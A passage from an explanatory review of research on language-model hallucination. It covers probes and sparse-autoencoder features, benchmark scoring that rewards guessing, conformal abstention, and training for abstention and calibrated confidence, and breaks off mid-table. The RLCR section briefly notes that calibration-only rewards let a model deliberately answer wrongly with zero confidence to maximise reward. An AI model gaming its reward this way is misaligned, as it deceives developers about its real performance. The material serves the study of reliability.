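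Farquhar and colleagues call wrong answers that vary from sample to sample "confabulations". For example, one model sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes did not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word in the opposite sense, for errors that recur however the question is phrased, so results about "confabulation" from different papers may not be comparable.

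### Probes on hidden activations

A model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden activation, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. A linear probe takes one such list, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe measures how far the activation lies along one direction. It can read the activation at the end of a question, before the model has written anything, so it takes far less compute than sampling ten answers.

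According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that classifiers trained on a model's activations were better at predicting whether a statement was true than the probability the model assigned to its text. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy, which avoids most of the computation needed to calculate it directly.

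Probes are usually very accurate on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, but they may have learned something specific to that dataset. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested this with three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems that lack a quantity, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions whose answer nobody knows. Within a dataset, the average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and results were similar for questions about passages. But probes trained on one set of questions whose answer nobody knows scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on a set of maths problems, about the same as chance.

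The high within-dataset scores on the first of those two datasets are hard to interpret because its answerable questions came from trivia collections, while its unanswerable ones, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", came from elsewhere. A classifier that only counted words, without access to the model, reached 0.94 on this dataset. The maths results are more convincing because one of the maths sets pairs each answerable problem with a slightly edited unanswerable version, and a word-counting classifier fails on that set.

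Probes trained on single questions also made errors in conversations where users revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In 74 to 98% of these conversations, the probes indicated too early that the model had enough information, typically one or two messages before the model could have solved the task.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe finds a direction for a distinction that its designers have chosen and labeled. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns directions, called features, without labels. It reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few features selected from many thousands. Researchers can then look for features that are active only on a particular kind of text.

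Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to test whether Google's Gemma 2 models represent which names they know. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. In each category, they scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They then chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four categories, to exclude features specific to one category, such as films.

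The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active than the known-name ones on the titles of songs released after the models' training.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the activation x by adding a multiple α of a feature's direction d:

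x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but adding the known-name feature made it invent an answer.

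The researchers found these features using the base model, but the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of declining to answer. The unknown-name feature also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model. The model normally uses this attention to retrieve facts about the name.

This suggests how a hallucination could arise without any intervention. A name may be familiar enough to activate the known-name feature even though the model never learned the fact in question, so the model gives a plausible answer instead of abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, likewise summarise earlier mechanistic work as finding that misfires in entity recognition produce hallucinations. The Gemma experiments show that such a misfire can cause a false answer, but not how often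 it does. The added direction was about twice the size of the normal activation, and adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average.

### Why a model answers despite the signal

If a model represents that a question is unanswerable, it could use that information to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues studied why it often does not. They examined the point at which the model has read the question but has not started to write. It then has a raw score, called a logit, for every possible first token. Some tokens usually begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers treated all the others as beginning an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

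Δ = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The study tested ten fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions either had no known answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or required several steps of reasoning with one supporting document missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so the models had useful information about whether a question was answerable. Even so, the margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

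The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce the margin. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. The researchers gave each component a gate that could turn it down or off, and adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed every gate toward open in one run and toward closed in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. The components whose gates did not move make up what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

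Components that the paper classes as promoting an answer tend to come earlier in the model than those it classes as promoting abstention. In the first 80% of the layers, the contributions added up in favour of answering, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, later components sharply reduced the margin in favour of answering. When the model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that followed was too weak to make the model abstain.

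Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced wrong decisions to answer from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but increased needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Multiplying the abstention components' output by 1,000 still did not eliminate wrong decisions to answer, whereas multiplying the answering components' output by 10 almost eliminated needless abstentions.

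Removing the answering components made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. This does not fit a simple account in which one group pushes towards answering and the other pushes weakly against it. The answering components therefore seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing the model to answer.

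Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components as its input. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the sign of the margin did. The same kind of network did no better than the margin when given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. A strong existing detector that reads whole activations reached about 79%, so the gain over the best alternative was only about 2 points. Most of the improvement over the margin came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The accuracy figures imply that wrong decisions to answer fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%.

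Semantic entropy did poorly on these questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. One likely reason is that ten abstentions match each other in meaning as closely as ten correct answers do.

A model that does not know a fact can also give a vaguer answer that is still true. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that speakers are expected to give as much information as needed but to assert only what they know. For example, someone who knows that the cyclist Allan Peiper is Australian but not where he was born might say "somewhere in Australia" instead of guessing a town.

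The researchers used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose training text is public. In statements about people, companies and products, they replaced the real names with invented ones that rarely or never occur in the training text. In models with more than 2 billion weights, probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. A second set of probes could predict from the activation just before the answer whether the answer would be specific or general.

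The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names. In a comparison of ready-made completions, the larger models assigned higher probability to an incorrect specific completion than to a correct general one, while the smaller models did the opposite.

This is limited evidence about chatbots because the Pythia models are base models. People rarely write that someone "was born in a region in his country", so a general answer is improbable as text even when it is more honest. The study does show that a model can represent whether a name is familiar without using this to adjust how specific its answer is. It remains open whether fine-tuning could teach a model to make that adjustment, as it apparently linked familiarity to refusals in Gemma.

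### Errors that look like knowledge

These signals are much less useful when a model has learned something false. If it had learned the vaccine claim as a fact, it would recognise the subject, give the claim a high probability and repeat it in every sample, so the semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect consistent errors learned from training data.

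Estimates of the frequency of consistent errors depend on which errors researchers examine. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. Huang and colleagues looked only at errors with a mean probability of at least 0.95, and found that fine-tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in all ten samples for 68.4% of them. Estimates also depend on temperature, because lower temperatures make samples more alike. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

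Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on fine-tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, found 0.78 to 0.81 for each family of chat models they tested. Huang and colleagues used newer models and a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, but these differences may not explain the gap. Before relying on semantic entropy, a developer would need to test it on the model in question.

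In a more direct experiment, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared errors that draw on learned associations with errors that do not, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago. For an obscure person, a model may pick any plausible city.

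The researchers asked two base models 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about that person. They classed the others as unassociated. Then they tested how well several signals could tell each type of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama-3-8B were:

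| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The results for Mistral-7B were similar. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. After training to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that type, but after the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of the corresponding new questions.

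Associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers somewhat, because the sorting selected errors that rely on the person's name as heavily as correct answers do. But the sorting does not explain why token probabilities and repeated answers, which played no part in it, also failed to distinguish the two. The experiment still tests learned falsehoods only indirectly, because a model can link Obama to Chicago without having read that he was born there, whereas a myth such as the vaccine claim is stated in the training text.

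Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were concentrated on well-known people. For the least-read Wikipedia subjects, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-read subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly a third of the errors were the type that the signals detect poorly. A detector that performs well on questions about obscure people may therefore miss many of the errors in answers about famous people.

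## When to answer and when to abstain

A signal such as semantic entropy gives each answer a score, but someone still has to choose the cutoff at which the model should abstain. The right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

### The break-even confidence

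Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L)

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, and the average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if p is above | Average score at p = 0.6 |
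|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The system should decline when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

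A test can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, a model should answer only when p is above 0.75, just as it should when the penalty for an error is 3.

The rule works only if p is close to the real success rate. If the penalty for an error is 5 points, the threshold is about 0.83. A model that reports a confidence of 0.9 but is right 75% of the time will then answer and lose half a point per answer on average.

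### Accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. An error and an abstention both score zero, so L is 0 and any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

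Imagine two models that each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 50 more right. The guessing model has the higher accuracy, 55% against 50%, although it gives 450 wrong answers and the other gives none. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, the guessing model would score 100 and the abstaining model 500.

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in 2025. The benchmarks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing software problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that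 does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which does not measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrong is perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer 0% confidence.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and which models to release, so Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for the hallucination that remains after later training. Their review shows that the incentive to guess exists but does not measure how much hallucination it causes in current models. Better models will not remove the incentive entirely because, as OpenAI notes, some real questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or search tools.

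### Stating the penalty in the question

Human exams often penalise wrong answers, and students usually know this in advance. Benchmarks that penalise models have traditionally done so only at scoring, without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The prompt could say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the prompt could tell the model to make its best guess. They recommend adding such rubrics to the main existing benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other tests reward guessing.

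Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, differ in how often they abstain on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that includes one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the prompt contained no rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without a rubric did not come from knowing less.

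Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple check that reduces hallucination. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The researchers ran this check on four frontier models, with and without a stated rubric. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it.

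| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. Yet it removes many more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The check would therefore improve Gemini's score if the scoring deducted more than about half a point for each wrong answer. For the other three models, a smaller penalty would be enough.

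With a stated rubric, the check raises every score in the table. Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because the prompt at L = 0 tells the model never to abstain, and the different check used there picks the better of the two answers. At L = 1, the original check helps even if the prompt does not mention the penalty. Models without the check provide clearer evidence for stating the rubric. At L = 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

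One objection to open rubrics is that real users rarely say how much an error would harm them, so a model that behaves well under such a rubric may still guess too often in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a rubric are closer to real use. They add that such questions could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, if the scoring reflected the harm in each case, although that harm is hard to assess. They favor open rubrics because a stated penalty makes clear what the model should do, and testing several penalties shows whether the model can adjust.

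This is a good argument for using open rubrics to test whether developers and users can control abstention, but it does not settle how cautious a model should be when a user states no penalty. *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures how useful models are when errors have different costs, notes that an earlier measure called AUGRC assumes these costs are already available and gives no way to estimate them for each question.

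### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In the SimpleQA experiment, the models generally abstained more when the rubric gave a higher threshold, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an even weaker response to penalties. The models still rarely abstained as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores became strongly negative. Instructing them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved when the researchers made that decision for the models by applying the best threshold to the models' stated confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty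 appears only in the prompt.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the prompts present the stakes. Kalai and colleagues' prompts described a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, although the two wordings seemed to work about equally well in a small comparison. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises other work in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

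Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, obtained a larger effect with a prompt that asked for a confidence score, gave principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and stated how responses would be scored: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for an abstention. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, the prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage, the share of questions it answered, from 97% to 56%. Of the answers it gave, the share that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from about 52% to 20% and correct answers from about 45% to 36%.

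That is a large improvement, but GPT-5 mini still answered too often. With these payoffs, answering beats abstaining only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. A calibrated model that followed this rule would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. Keeping only the 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt, and 32% of the kept answers were wrong. For the other two models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt worked better than selecting answers by stated confidence.

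Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced behaviour most. Some of this follows from the decision rule: raising that reward from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75, while raising the penalty from 1 to 1.1 moves it only to about 0.71.

A simpler prompt told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and the results varied widely between models. Coverage was 70% for Gemini, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama. A developer who relies on such an instruction has to test the model to know how often it will abstain.

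### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Software outside the model can apply a threshold consistently, but a threshold of 0.75 means little if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Conformal methods avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from a set of calibration questions with known answers. The score only needs to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it doesn't have to be a probability.

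Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, begin by running the model on n calibration questions. They record the score of each answer and whether it was right. For any threshold, they can then count the wrong answers that the model would have given instead of abstaining. They choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

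where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the number of wrong answers plus 1 can be at most 50, so the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. If a threshold of 7 lets through 62, a threshold of 8 lets through 47 and a threshold of 9 lets through 30, the method chooses 8.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the model will get the next question wrong. If that question were added to the 999 calibration questions, we could choose the lowest threshold that lets through at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those 50 is at most 5%. The real method has to choose its threshold without seeing the new question, so it allows only 49 errors among the 999 calibration questions. This makes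 its threshold at least as strict as the one chosen using all 1,000.

This guarantees that, on average, the model will give a wrong answer to at most 5% of all questions. That total includes the questions it abstains on, so a model that always abstains meets the limit, and the selective risk can be much higher than 5%. For example, a model that answers only 200 of the 999 calibration questions and gets 49 wrong meets the limit, even though about a quarter of its answers are wrong.

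"On average" covers the choice of calibration questions as well as the questions that users ask, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too low. For 999 calibration questions and a 5% limit, one of the paper's formulas implies that the true error rate will be at most about 8.8% for at least 95% of calibration sets. A developer who needs stronger assurance can use a stricter version of the method, which makes the model abstain more often.

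Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro with two scores: the probability of the answer's text, and how many of ten additional samples agreed with the answer, as judged by the model. On a set of puzzles about people's timetables, some of which produced long answers, they set a 10% limit on the error rate and used 3,200 calibration examples. With the agreement score, the model abstained on 11% of questions and had a measured error rate of 6.5%. With the probability score, it abstained on 22% and had a measured error rate of 8.4%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores worked about equally well.

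These error rates depend on correct marking. The researchers used the language model to decide whether each timetable answer matched the reference answer, and adjusted this marking using 100 answers they had checked by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the model may then have to abstain very often. For example, the agreement score can't detect falsehoods that the model repeats in every sample. If more than 49 of the 999 calibration answers are such falsehoods, the only threshold that meets the 5% limit makes the model abstain on every question.

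### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

If a biography contains twenty correct statements and one invented date, withholding the whole text would also discard the correct statements. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove the least certain claims and keep the rest.

In the tests, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then split it into separate claims. It also wrote five alternative answers, and each claim's score depended on how many of them supported it. The method removed claims that scored below a threshold, and GPT-4 combined the rest into a new text. From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the method removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career. If no claims remained, GPT-4 replied that it did not know enough to respond fully.

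To choose the threshold, Mohri and Hashimoto first find the lowest value for each calibration answer at which all the remaining claims are true and stay true at any higher threshold. With 999 calibration answers and a target of 80%, they would take the 800th smallest of these values, because 80% of 1,000 is 800. A new answer from the same source then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims. As with whole-answer abstention, an empty answer counts as a success.

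The method worked on all three datasets, but the share of claims it removed varied. On biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly 25–30% to 80% and removed about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, an improvement of about 15 percentage points required removing about a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, a similar improvement required removing only about a tenth.

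Mohri and Hashimoto marked 50 answers per dataset and used half of them at a time for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share of fully correct answers was close to the target, but the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points. A developer with a calibration set this small could therefore miss the target by a wide margin.

### A guarantee for the answers given

Users see only the answers, so they may care more about how often those are right than about errors as a share of all questions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore aim for a lower limit on the share of correct answers among the questions that the model answers. A developer first chooses the share of questions to answer. The limit is then approximately

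(share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

Suppose a model gets 60% of the calibration questions right. The developer sets the threshold so that the model answers half of all questions, and this keeps 75% of its correct answers. These correct answers make up 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of all questions. Dividing by the 50% of questions it answers gives 90%, so about nine in ten of the model's answers should be right. The full formula adjusts slightly for the size of the calibration set, but it treats the accuracy on that set as the model's true accuracy, which makes the limit less strict than the guarantees from the two 2024 methods.

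A better score keeps more of the correct answers at the same coverage. Xu and colleagues base their score on the MLPs, which they regard as the main place where a model stores facts. At each layer, they measure how much the MLP contributes to the activation, how much it changes the activation's direction, and whether the resulting activation resembles those from earlier correct or incorrect answers. A small classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

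On Gemma 3 4B, this score had a higher AUROC than eight other methods on all six datasets tested. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 on school maths problems to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Under conformal abstention, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right. The score needs labelled examples for training. The study used only models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the advantage may not hold for much larger ones.

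### When the questions change

All of these methods assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose a threshold lets through wrong answers on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If one calibration question in six is hard, the average error rate is 5%, which just meets the limit. If half of the users' questions are hard, the rate rises to 11% with the same model and threshold. Even when the average is 5%, people who ask only hard questions get wrong answers 20% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee also covers only an average over inputs, so the error rate may be much higher for a particular subject or user.

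*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested removing doubtful claims from the answers of systems that use retrieved documents. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims came from another model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined a related method, which gives a set of possible answers that should usually include the right one. On one dataset, the sets included the right answer 90% of the time when the method was calibrated and used under the same conditions. When the conditions differed, the figure fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst cases. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the average fell only from 91% to 83%. A developer who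 changes the model or its settings therefore needs to check the threshold again on newly marked answers.

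## Training a model to say how sure it is

Developers can train a model to decline questions it cannot answer, or to state a confidence next to each answer, instead of using a threshold to filter the answers of a finished model. Either way, they have to overcome an incentive that ordinary training creates.

### What right-or-wrong rewards teach

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of any confidence the model states, so it encourages guessing just as accuracy scoring does.

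*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this training on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. Training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model would get the same figures if it stated 100% confidence in every answer and 37% of its answers were wrong. On six other datasets, the training barely changed accuracy but raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

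*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, whose score on a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training on maths problems. Huang and colleagues traced part of the overconfidence in chat models to preference training, so right-or-wrong rewards are not the only cause.

### Training a model to decline

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of declining to answer. In R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, the model first answers a set of training questions. The developer keeps the correct answer to each question the model got right and replaces the answer with "I don't know" for the rest. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to decline questions like the ones it got wrong.

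Models trained this way still refuse some questions they could answer and guess at others they cannot. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou et al., 2026) attributes these errors to the training labels. A lucky guess gets a question labelled as known, and a badly formatted answer can get one labelled as unknown. Two questions about which the model is equally unsure may therefore get opposite labels, so fine-tuning trains it both to answer and to refuse at the same level of uncertainty.

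Their method, GeoDe, removes these doubtful examples. An and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to separate known from unknown ones. The probe's boundary is the set of activations h for which w · h + b = 0, and the distance of any activation from it is

d = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. Near the boundary lies what they call the "gray zone", where the probe's AUROC fell below 0.6. They applied the probe to the remaining training questions and fine-tuned only on the 25% farthest from the boundary.

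The results are scored from 0 to 100, combining a measure of answering known questions correctly with a measure of declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 after R-Tuning and 77.6 after GeoDe. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave only 73.2, which supports the explanation. But a simpler filter, which kept questions only if ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, reached 76.2 without a probe, nearly half of GeoDe's improvement over R-Tuning.

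The models still lost many right answers. In a test where each question came with a document containing the answer, the original model got 71% right and 29% wrong. R-Tuning lowered these figures to 61% and 12%, and the better of two versions of GeoDe lowered them to 56% and 9%. Compared with R-Tuning, GeoDe reduced right answers by five points and wrong answers by about three. An and colleagues also varied the share of training examples labelled as known, and right and wrong answers rose together. They conclude that abstention fine-tuning cannot eliminate both wrong answers and the loss of right ones at once.

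*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that the labels also go out of date. "I don't know" is the right target only for the model that failed the question, and further training may change which questions that model can answer. A developer who reuses old labels may train a newer model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

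Even with perfect labels, a model that refuses when unsure will withhold many right answers if its confidence separates right and wrong answers poorly. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A model that gives these answers with a stated confidence lets the user decide which ones are good enough.

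### Rewarding calibrated confidence

To train a model to state its confidence, Damani and colleagues added one term to the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while one given with 0.1 earns −0.01.

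If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%. With accurate confidences, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. Overstating the confidence in the first answer as 0.9 would reduce its average reward to 0.27.

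The reward needs both terms. If it had only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, allowed this.

Some other scoring rules would reopen it. The logarithmic score also favours accurate confidence, but it penalises confident errors without limit. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an accurately stated confidence of p an average reward of

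p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

The derivation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether a model can estimate p. The reward also does not train the model to abstain, since even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. So the user or other software still has to apply a threshold.

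In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one and a third had neither, so the amount of missing information varied. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, then gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The table compares the trained model with the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning plus a second language model trained to predict whether each answer was right.

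| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
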